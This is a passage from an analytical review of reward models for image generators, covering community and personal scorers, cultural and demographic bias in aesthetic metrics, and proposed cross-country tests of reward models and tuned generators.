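|---|---|---|---|
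| Community Scorer | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| LLaVAScore (match to the prompt) | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Human Preference Score v2 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Same model without fine-tuning | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.50 means the scorer orders 75% of pairs correctly, and 0.22 means 61%. The improvement over the same model without fine-tuning is statistically significant in every community. The lead over LLaVAScore is not significant in any of them after correction for multiple tests, so it is uncertain whether fine-tuning on 300 ratings works better than a good general measure.

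The scorers were more clearly useful as filters. The researchers kept only images with a predicted rating of at least 4. This let through 20% to 50% of the images that the leads considered bad, compared with 95% to 100% with the model without fine-tuning. The filter also kept 69% to 90% of the good images.

The ratings measure how well an image portrays a community, not its beauty or technical quality. The lead for the Kenyan organisation for people with vision impairments would give a high rating to a respectful picture of a pupil using a braille device in an inclusive classroom, even if the device had faults. The leads also found preference pairs difficult, and couldn't consistently say whether it was worse to portray a disabled adult as a child or to leave out the disability. Forcing a choice between two such images would have produced a label with little information.

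The researchers defend letting one person speak for a community on the grounds that the leads earned their authority by consulting other members. The Kenyan organisation represents more than 3,000 learners with vision impairments. Its lead spent three months on the project before rating any images. That time included a workshop with 16 people with vision impairments and visits where more than 50 members helped make and review photographs. This gives the lead a better claim to represent the community than an anonymous annotator has. Discussion can also produce a considered position that an average of quick votes would miss.

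Even so, the test shows only that a scorer can partly reproduce the judgments of the person who trained it. No other members rated the test images, so nobody knows how many would agree with the lead. An advocacy organisation may also want pictures that improve public attitudes, while some members would rather include ordinary or unhappy moments. One lead also rated some images again after six months, and the two sets of ratings agreed only moderately (a weighted kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers found that the lead had become more alert to small errors.

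A sensible compromise would be to keep the lead's ratings for training and ask 20 or 30 other members to rate a sample of the same images. If they broadly agree, the score can reasonably be taken to represent the community. If they split by age or region, the organisation can decide whether it needs more than one score. Until someone has done this check, it is safer to use a Community Scorer to flag bad portrayals than as a reward for training a generator.

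### Personal scores

Learning a separate reward model for each user would take far too many ratings. Most methods therefore assume that people differ in how they weigh a few shared components. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes one version, low-rank reward modelling:

$$r_u(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{uk}\,v_k(x)$$

All users share the functions $v_k$, and only the weights $w_{uk}$ are specific to user $u$. One function might respond to detail and another to warm colours, although training doesn't guarantee such clear meanings. With the functions fixed, a new user needs only $K$ weights, which can be estimated from a few comparisons.

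Other methods describe a user's taste differently. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) treats it as a hidden variable to infer from the user's choices. *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (Lee, Heo and Lee, 2025) uses a vision-language model to write a reason for each of the user's past choices, then a second model to turn those reasons into criteria for judging new images. Because the criteria are written, users could read and correct them.

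Some impressive results come from tests that are too easy. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) learns each user's weights for a set of existing reward scores and reaches about 90% accuracy on new pairs from simulated users. Each simulated user's choices came from a weighted sum of the same scores, so the weights the method had to recover were certain to exist. Real people may care about things that none of the scores measures.

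PAMELA, the dataset by Maerten and colleagues, is a harder test because it has about 70,000 ratings by real people, with 15 raters per image. Their model combines the image, the prompt, a description of the image's content and style, the user's demographics, and a list of numbers learned for each user in the training data. They trained it on PAMELA, PARA and LAPIS.

A new user has no learned numbers, so the model borrows them from similar people. The new user rates 15 images, and the model averages the visual features of those images, giving more weight to the ones with higher ratings:

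$$p_u=\frac{\sum_i r_{ui}\,v_i}{\sum_i r_{ui}}$$

Here $r_{ui}$ is the user's rating of image $i$, and $v_i$ is the list of the image's features. The model then finds the five training users whose averages are most similar to the user's and combines their learned numbers, giving the most weight to the closest matches.

For 27 new users, this model picked the image the person had rated higher in 66.3% of pairs, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3. Both are far below the 83% to 85% calculated for a perfect personal score in Vienna, although the images and raters were different. Many of the errors involved images that the person had rated almost equally. Leaving out such pairs raised the model's accuracy to nearly 80%.

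The two-point lead can't be credited to personalisation, because PAMELA's model learned from ratings of the same kind of image on the same scale, while HPSv3 did not. When Maerten and colleagues removed the personal numbers from their model, accuracy across the three datasets fell from 73.1% to 71.2% for users in the training data but rose from 70.6% to 71.9% for new users. Giving new users numbers from similar people therefore seems to have made predictions for them slightly worse.

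Accuracy also depended on how many images new users had rated. With only five, accuracy on PAMELA was at most 64.1%, no better than HPSv3's. It peaked at 15 images and fell to 65.1% with 20 or 25. More ratings should not normally lower accuracy, so probably either the matching method is unreliable or 27 people are too few to show a clear trend. Maerten and colleagues also compared these settings on the test users, which tends to overstate the best setting's accuracy.

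Pairs on which two users disagree are a better test of personalisation. If one person prefers image A and another prefers image B, a model that gives each image the same score for everyone is right about one person and wrong about the other, so its accuracy is exactly 50%. PAMELA's model got 61.4% for users in its training data and 55.2% for new ones, so it had learned something about individual taste, but could infer only a little of it from 15 ratings.

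### Do people prefer the personalised images?

Maerten and colleagues also tested whether personal scores lead to better pictures. A language model rewrote each prompt in up to five rounds of 20 versions, and a reward model chose the best result each time. Six people, all from the training data, then chose between the finished images for 18 prompts. The last column converts the resulting Elo ratings into the share of comparisons that each kind of image would win against the original:

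| Images | Elo rating | Expected wins against unoptimised images |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised for the viewer | 1065 | 57% |
| Optimised for another participant | 1038 | 53% |
| Unoptimised | 1016 | – |
| Optimised with HPSv3 | 959 | 42% |
| Optimised with Q-Align, a general quality model | 922 | 37% |

People preferred images made for them over images made for someone else, but only by about 54 to 46. Almost half of the gain over the unoptimised images therefore came from changes that also suited other participants.

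People liked images optimised with HPSv3 less than unoptimised ones. Maerten and colleagues describe images optimised with general models as oversaturated, with a generic "AI look". HPSv3 predicted new users' ratings almost as well as PAMELA's model did, so a score can be fairly accurate on ordinary images and still produce worse images when a generator is pushed hard to maximise it. The study used one generator, and six people can't represent a population. It also doesn't show that light use of a general score is harmful, and people had earlier preferred images selected with PickScore 71.4% of the time.

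### What age and nationality add

In PAMELA, demographics such as age and nationality added very little to predictions based on a person's rating history. Removing demographics lowered the rank correlation between predicted and actual ratings by 0.008 for new users, and slightly improved predictions for users in the training data. Maerten and colleagues didn't report a version without both demographics and personal numbers, so we can't tell how useful demographics are on their own. They also didn't separate nationality from age and gender.

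Chen and colleagues' best models, which used descriptions of the raters, correlated at 0.74 with individuals' ratings of photographs and 0.71 with their ratings of artworks, compared with 0.57 and 0.38 for a model trained only on average scores. The improvement may not come from demographics. The same people appeared in training and testing, and the descriptions also included personality scores for PARA, the photograph dataset, and detailed measures of art interest and knowledge for LAPIS, the artwork dataset. That may be enough detail to identify a person, so the models could have learned individual tastes instead of demographic patterns. For people from demographic groups left out of training, the correlations fell to between 0.45 and 0.59 for photographs and between 0.11 and 0.57 for artworks.

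A standard statistical formula shows how a developer could use group information and then gradually drop it. To estimate how much detail a user likes, combine the user's own history with the group's average:

$$\hat\theta_u=\frac{n}{n+k}\,\bar y_u+\frac{k}{n+k}\,\theta_g$$

Here $\theta_g$ is the group's average preference, $\bar y_u$ is the average level of detail suggested by the user's $n$ past ratings, and $k$ is the noise variance of one rating divided by the variance between people in the group. When $k$ is 4, the group's average gets all the weight before the first rating, half after four ratings, and a tenth after 36. The more the people in a group differ from one another, the faster the weight on the group's average should fall.

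Users can also be grouped by taste rather than nationality. *PALATE* (2026), a method for retouching portraits, adds a layer between the general model and the individual that captures what users with similar taste have in common. A student in Seoul might share a taste for muted, simple pictures with an architect in Lagos. Grouping them by their choices uses that similarity directly, and neither has to reveal where they live. PAMELA's weak results for new users suggest that finding such groups from a few ratings is still difficult.

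### Stereotypes and narrow tastes

Using nationality as a clue to taste risks stereotyping. In Komar and Melamid's poll, Kenyans preferred a landscape in a realistic American style, so a system that gave Kenyan users recognisably African landscapes could misjudge their taste. In the earlier calculation for first impressions of faces, a perfect score for a person's country was only about one percentage point more accurate than a perfect single score for everyone. With so little to gain, developers have a weak case for guessing a user's nationality from an address or a language, especially if the user can't see or correct the guess.

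Age can be misleading in the same way. When Maerten and colleagues steered images towards the average profile of younger users, the colours became more saturated. They conclude that existing reward models have overfitted to the tastes of dominant groups of annotators. This is plausible, since HPDv3's annotators are young, but the evidence is how the researchers' own model changed images when given an age profile. The preference study didn't check whether younger people preferred the more saturated images.

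Using each user's past choices avoids these guesses but can narrow what the user sees. If a user picks muted pictures a few times, the generator shows more of them, and the user has fewer chances to pick anything else. Those choices then count as further evidence of a taste for muted pictures in the next round of training. Halpern and colleagues mention calls to limit personalisation for this reason.

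Personal scores may still preserve more variety across a whole population than a single score would, even if each user sees less of it. A generator that shows four images could use the personal score to choose three and pick the fourth from a style the user has rarely seen. This uses one of the four places to test whether the personal score is wrong about the user's taste.

People also make pictures for others. A teacher in Nairobi making a classroom poster wants one her pupils will like, and a reward model trained on her own choices could predict their taste less well than a group score would. The generator should let her say who the picture is for.

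## Testing a reward model across cultures

A reward model's score can predict its own raters' preferences well but those of people elsewhere poorly. A developer can check for this with three tests. The *local accuracy test* compares the score with choices by new raters in each country. The *matched-image test* compares scores for images that differ only in cultural tradition. In the *blind test*, people in several countries judge pictures a generator made before and after tuning, without being told which are which.

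### Accuracy in each country

The local accuracy test should use raters and images that don't appear in the training data. Otherwise a model can do well by learning the habits of a few prolific raters. The test should also include some countries that are missing from the training data, because a generator will have users in places where nobody recruited raters.

Accuracy figures from two countries aren't directly comparable, because people may agree with each other more in one than in the other. Suppose a model predicts a share $a$ of choices in a country, and two people from that country agree on a share $h$ of pairs. Under the same assumptions as the earlier accuracy limits, the model's correlation with the country's average taste is

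$$r=\frac{\sin\left(\pi(a-\tfrac12)\right)}{\sqrt{\sin\left(\pi(h-\tfrac12)\right)}}$$

In this invented example, the model looks worse in country B but follows average taste equally well in both:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters agree | 70% | 62% |
| Best possible accuracy for a group score | 78% | 71% |
| Model's accuracy | 68% | 64% |
| Model's correlation with average taste | 0.70 | 0.70 |

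If the model had reached 66% in both countries, the equal scores would have looked fair even though the correlations would have been 0.63 in country A and 0.79 in country B.

The rate of agreement also depends on whom the developer recruits. *Back to the Communities*, a 2025 evaluation of how image generators portray different cultures, found high agreement in its Irish and Pakistani groups, each made up of women in the same age range. In the Swiss group, two French speakers rated the coherence of an image of "a person in Switzerland" 5 and 4 out of 5, while a German speaker rated it 1. A narrow sample can make a country look more united than it is, so each country's sample needs a similar mix of people.

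### How well automatic metrics follow local raters

*CULTURALFRAMES* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) is the best large comparison of this kind. Its 983 prompts cover family life, greetings, etiquette, religion and important dates in ten countries, including Iran, Japan, Brazil and Poland. Four generators produced 3,637 images. Three people from the relevant country rated each image for its match to the prompt, its quality and any stereotypes, then gave it an overall score.

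Raters found a mismatch between the image and the prompt 44% of the time. Some images contradicted the prompt, such as pictures that left out the doll when the prompt described Polish children floating a Marzanna doll down a river. Others broke expectations that the prompt didn't state, such as that a Hindu wedding would include a sacred fire.

Nayak and colleagues then compared several automatic metrics with the human ratings. The two strongest were UnifiedReward, a reward model trained on varied human judgments, and VIEScore, which asks the multimodal model GPT-4o for a score and an explanation. The table gives rank correlations:

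| | Match to prompt | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| VIEScore | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Another human rater | 0.38 | 0.42 |

A metric that perfectly captured what local raters have in common should do better than an individual rater, reaching at least $\sqrt{0.38}$, or 0.62, for match to the prompt and 0.65 overall. The best metrics reach about half those values, though they look fairly close to the human raters.

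None of the metrics tracked ratings of image quality well. UnifiedReward reached 0.17, and DeQA, a model built specifically to assess image quality, was close to zero. HPSv2 did relatively well on quality but poorly on the overall score. Nayak and colleagues suggest that its training data had too little variety in annotators and prompts. That may be right, but the poor result could also arise because HPSv2 learned which images people prefer, while these raters had just answered several questions that had them look for mistakes.

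These correlations combine ten countries, so they can't show whether a metric works equally well in each. It may not, because raters' comments differed by country. In Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil, about two thirds of the comments concerned things the prompt had stated. In Japan and Iran, only about a third did, and most of the rest concerned missing rituals, clothing or local settings. A metric that checks only the words of the prompt would miss more of what Japanese and Iranian raters object to. Raters in Asian countries also tended to give lower scores, which may account for part of the gap between metrics and people in the combined figures.

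Instructions to consider culture improved the metric only slightly. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the instructions they had written for human raters, its correlation with human ratings of how well images matched the prompt rose from 0.30 to 0.32. General training in judging images made a larger difference. UnifiedReward, which had this training, reached 0.31, compared with 0.17 for the model it was built from.

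### Accurate pictures and appealing pictures

CulturalFrames mostly measures whether a picture shows a culture accurately, rather than whether people in that culture like it. People in Lagos may find a picture of a Lagos wedding dull even if the clothes are right, or like a beautiful one that gets the clothes wrong. The benchmark's overall score correlated more strongly with match to the prompt (0.68) than with image quality (0.45), so a reward model could do well on it by detecting errors.

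The same limit applies to the culturally aware reward model in *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* (Chang and Chen, 2026). The model was trained on pairs of CulturalFrames images and uses the Bradley–Terry formula and a fixed instruction to look for authentic local details and penalise stereotypes. In 83.5% of pairs, it picked the image that local raters had scored higher. VQAScore, a metric based on questions about the image, did so in 76.8% of pairs, and PickScore in 68.0%.

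This is a promising result for detecting cultural errors, but the comparison favours the new model. Unlike the other metrics, it was trained on the same kind of pairs as the test. Chang and Chen also removed the 9% of pairs with the closest human scores, and the test set had only about 500 pairs. Accuracy fell to 74.7% without the cultural instruction, but the researchers removed that instruction only during testing, so part of the drop may come from giving the model an input unlike those it was trained on.

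To test whether a reward model has learned a culture's taste, a developer should collect judgments of accuracy and preference separately. One group of local raters first marks anything wrong with how each image shows their culture. A second group then sees pairs of images that both passed and chooses the one they like better in each pair. A reward model that predicts the errors but not the choices has learned facts about the culture but not its taste.

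### Can a model stand in for local raters?

Recruiting people in many countries is expensive, so developers may instead ask a multimodal model to answer as an American or Chinese rater would. *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 626 generated images of food, fashion and architecture, half American and half Chinese. Five American and five Chinese raters answered questions that called for an evaluation, which can depend on culture. For example, many Americans associate convenience-store food with low quality, but many people in China see convenience stores as a source of fresh meals.

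The raters agreed well within each group (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the two groups' average ratings correlated at −0.12. Both groups recognised which culture each image showed, so they disagreed about its value rather than its content. The correlation doesn't describe Americans and Chinese people in general, because the researchers wanted questions that would divide the groups and had only ten raters.

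Six multimodal models, three American and three Chinese, then rated the same images on the same five-point scale. Their ratings differed from the American consensus by an average of 1.37 points and from the Chinese consensus by 1.03. Much of this gap arose because the models rarely gave low ratings, not because they shared Chinese taste. They gave a 1 or 2 in only 6% to 16% of cases, although the American average was 2 or lower for about a third of the images. Chinese raters often scored those images higher than Americans did, so a model that avoids low ratings will seem to agree with them.

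Telling the models to answer as Americans reduced the lean but didn't remove it. On a scale from −1 (the Chinese consensus) to 1 (the American consensus), their ratings of Chinese images averaged −0.20 with an American persona. Adding five example ratings moved that average closer to the Chinese consensus, to between −0.30 and −0.37, with little difference between examples from American and Chinese raters. The country where a model was developed had a small effect. A model prompted to answer as a local rater may help find images worth checking, but it can't replace local people in the test.

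### A museum test of the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor

The matched-image test checks for a different problem, whether a score favours one tradition's pictures over another's. Taylor and colleagues came close to such a test when they ran the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. The predictor had learned mostly from photography contest voters and AI enthusiasts. The study focused on images that scored 6.5 or more, a common threshold for "high-quality" training images.

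Only 177 images reached it. None showed African, Oceanian, Native American, Islamic, Egyptian or ancient West Asian art. Five departments supplied 97% of the images that scored 6 or more, although they held only 45% of the collection. The table shows those five departments, then six others:

| Department | Images | Median score | Scored 6 or more | Number at 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 21.1% | 35 |
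| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 8.2% | 15 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 4.1% | 60 |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 4.86 | 3.9% | 49 |
| Drawings and Prints | 60,889 | 5.06 | 0.7% | 13 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 0.03% | 1 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0% | 0 |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 0.02% | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0.11% | 0 |
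| Ancient West Asian Art | 6,093 | 4.41 | 0.02% | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 0.02% | 0 |

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor judges art by white, Western taste, but they acknowledge that a preference for flat, figurative pictures may explain part of the result. Their data suggest that this preference explains much of it. European sculpture and decorative art had almost the same median score as art from Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania, and reached a score of 6 less often than Islamic art. Greek and Roman art, which is central to the Western tradition, had the lowest median.

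The four departments with African, ancient American, Oceanian, Egyptian, Islamic and ancient West Asian art hold 38,607 images, none of which reached 6.5. If they reached it as often as images of European sculpture and decorative art, we would expect about one to pass, with a 36% chance that none would. The absence of passing images is therefore weak evidence that the predictor marks down non-Western art for being non-Western. The predictor may give low scores to photographs of single objects against plain backgrounds, wherever the objects come from.

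The Japanese results also complicate the conclusion. Sixty of the 177 images are Japanese woodblock prints, and Hokusai and Hiroshige, both known for landscapes, made 55 of the 177. Taylor and colleagues attribute this to the long Western fascination with "eastern" art. But the prints are also flat pictures that often show landscapes, which the predictor scores highly in Western art too. The Asian Art department has exactly 60 images above the threshold, so they are probably these prints. If so, no Chinese, Indian or Korean work in the department passed, and flatness alone might not explain why.

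Style also strongly affects scores in a second collection, WikiArt, where most of the artists are Western. Cityscapes, landscapes and portraits make up 39% of its 81,444 images but 73% of those that scored 6.5 or above. The predictor gave 208 of 214 paintings by Edouard Cortès, who painted realistic city scenes, at least 6.5. Only one of 762 works by Picasso scored that high, and none of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the predictor would be better described as a measure of photorealism.

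Even if medium and realism explain most of the museum results, a developer who filters training images at 6.5 will remove nearly everything from cultures whose best-known art is carved, woven or cast. A high threshold also magnifies small differences in average score. If two traditions' scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.5 and averages of 5.0 and 4.7, the first will pass 6.5 about eight times as often. The remedy is uncertain. If the predictor scores photographed objects too low, the developer could filter objects and paintings separately, but that wouldn't help if it also undervalues Chinese paintings.

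### Women in the captions

Taylor and colleagues also examined the captions of about 1.2 billion web images that scored at least 4.5. Captions that mentioned women were over-represented among images that scored 6.5 or above, while captions that mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people were under-represented. Mentions of Hindus, Buddhists and Christians were also more common than expected among those higher-scoring images, and mentions of Jews and Muslims were less common.

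Captions don't reliably record who is in a picture. The search for "white", for example, also finds white walls and wedding dresses, and captions often leave out that a person is white because writers take it for granted. Searches for "woman" are less ambiguous, but pictures of women may differ from pictures of men in lighting, pose or photographer. The edited-face tests help with this because they changed one trait at a time. The predictor's scores rose with earrings and fell with moustaches, so gender probably contributes to the difference, though the captions can't be used to measure how much.

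### What a matched comparison would need

A better test of cultural bias would compare pictures from different traditions that have the same subject, medium, size, level of detail and quality of reproduction. It could pair Persian manuscript paintings with European ones, and Chinese ink landscapes with European ink landscapes. Image generators can produce closer matches, such as the same valley from the same viewpoint in two styles. People who know each tradition should check that the pictures are good examples, because a generator may be worse at Chinese ink painting than at watercolour.

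*From Preferences to Prejudice* includes a 2025 benchmark that applies a similar method to images of people. The generated images show men and women of different ethnicities performing the same actions, such as baking. Three annotators checked each image, and in 97% of cases at least two agreed that the intended traits were visible. *Jury Duty* paired American and Chinese versions of the same subject and used the same generator settings for both. An American and a Chinese festive meal can still differ in colour, number of dishes and complexity, so culture isn't the only difference between the paired images, although the paper's authors claim it is.

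Matching the pictures too closely can remove some of the differences the test is about, such as one painting tradition's use of linear perspective and another's use of empty space. A developer can run the comparison twice, once with tightly matched pictures and once with typical examples of each tradition. If a gap appears only with the typical examples, the score probably depends on features such as perspective or realism rather than on small signs of where a picture comes from.

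A test for bias needs ratings from both cultures, since unequal scores might only mean that people prefer one set of pictures. Bao and colleagues found that Chinese and Western students each preferred paintings from their own tradition. With equal numbers of raters from each group, the Chinese paintings would average 4.77 and the Western ones 4.75. A reward model that scored the two sets very differently would therefore reflect one group's taste.

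A model with no preference between two traditions would favour a given one in 40 to 60 of 100 matched pairs about 96% of the time. The developer should score each pair with a neutral prompt, such as "a landscape painting", and with one that names the tradition. A model that favours the European picture under the neutral prompt has a cultural default. If it still favours that picture when the prompt asks for a Chinese ink painting, its scores contradict the user's request.

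### When a typical picture beats the right one

Some reward models rank stereotypical images above correct ones. Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026), in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, paired an image that fits the prompt with a more stereotypical image that gets one detail wrong, such as the number of books on a desk. In the pairs about people, which varied religion, nationality and sexual orientation, human majorities chose the correct image 86% of the time. PickScore ranked the correct image higher 34% of the time, HPSv2 38% and ImageReward 48%.

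A model that didn't detect the detail should be right about 50% of the time, so the results for PickScore and HPSv2 suggest that they gave the stereotypical image higher scores. Both models did about as badly with animals and objects, so the fault isn't specific to culture. It could still harm less familiar cultures most, because their clothes, rooms and ceremonies are the ones a model is likely to treat as untypical.

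The same conflict arises when users ask for something that most people find unattractive. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, took 300 ordinary captions and had a language model rewrite them to request effects such as blur, clashing colours, poor lighting or negative emotion. Generators made one image from each original caption and one from each rewritten version. The researchers then gave reward models the rewritten prompt and checked whether they scored the better-fitting image higher:

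| Scoring model | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| BLIP | 97% |
| CLIP | 91% |
| PickScore | 85% |
| ImageReward | 76% |
| MPS | 71% |
| HPSv2.1 | 57% |
| HPSv3 | 38% |

BLIP and CLIP scored high without preference training, which suggests that the prompts weren't too hard to understand and that preference training caused much of the problem. The language model that rewrote the prompts also supplied the correct answers, but its answers agreed closely with human ratings (a weighted kappa of 0.80).

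HPSv3 also did badly in a more controlled test. Guo and colleagues edited pictures of happy people to make them look angry, afraid or sad, and wrote prompts for those emotions. HPSv3 chose the right picture 19% of the time for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP reached at least 79% for each emotion.

The researchers found a similar preference when they tested 2,928 photographs with deliberate blur, grain or extreme exposure. HPSv3 scored clean generated images of the same content 5.9 points higher on average (on a scale of roughly 0 to 15), even when the prompt asked for the effect. This comparison is less controlled because it also sets photographs against generated images.

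The reward model HPSv3 gave about 10,000 paintings an average score of 5.86, which would place human art tenth of 12 on the model's own leaderboard of image generators. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, while polished AI images often score 10 to 15. The leaderboard images came from different prompts, so the ranking isn't a fair comparison, but the results do show that a high HPSv3 score is a poor guide to artistic importance.

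The method Guo and colleagues used would suit a cultural test, though they didn't compare cultures themselves. An image from a tradition that values rough surfaces or dim light could lose points in the same way as a deliberately grainy photograph. The argument for defaulting to majority taste doesn't apply here either, because the user has said what they want.

### Blind judgments of tuned images

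Even if a reward model passes the first two tests, a generator tuned to maximise its score can produce worse pictures. The blind test checks for this. People in each country write prompts, and the developer generates images from them before tuning, after light tuning and after heavy tuning. Local raters then compare the images in random order without knowing which version of the generator made them.

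The developer should report results for each country, because an overall improvement can hide a loss in one of them, as in the example of Northam and Southam. If 200 raters in each country made 20 comparisons each, the margin of error for a country's win rate would be about three percentage points, assuming individual raters' win rates typically vary by 15 points and ignoring differences between prompts.

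Existing studies cover parts of this test. In PAMELA's preference study, six people liked images optimised with HPSv3 less than unoptimised ones. Mannering and colleagues showed that tuning changes faces, but used a classifier to judge the faces. Guo and colleagues tested DanceFlux, a generator tuned with HPSv2.1 and CLIP. For about 64% of the rewritten prompts, its image fitted the request no better than the one it had made from the original caption. DanceFlux was also worse than Flux Dev, a less heavily tuned generator, at producing angry faces, and better at producing happy ones. Another generator, tuned with PickScore, showed no significant drop in how often it followed the rewritten prompts. The damage may therefore depend on the reward model, although automatic judges made these comparisons, and DanceFlux and the PickScore-tuned generator had different starting points.

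Some effects of tuning are visible only across many images. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports that optimising for reward models shifted the race and gender of people in generated images when the prompt specified neither, and sexualised some groups more than others. A rater who sees one portrait of a young woman can't tell that the generator now makes young women for almost every prompt. Raters should compare sets of images as well as pairs, such as 20 images of "a doctor" from before tuning and 20 from after, and say which set better represents the people they know.
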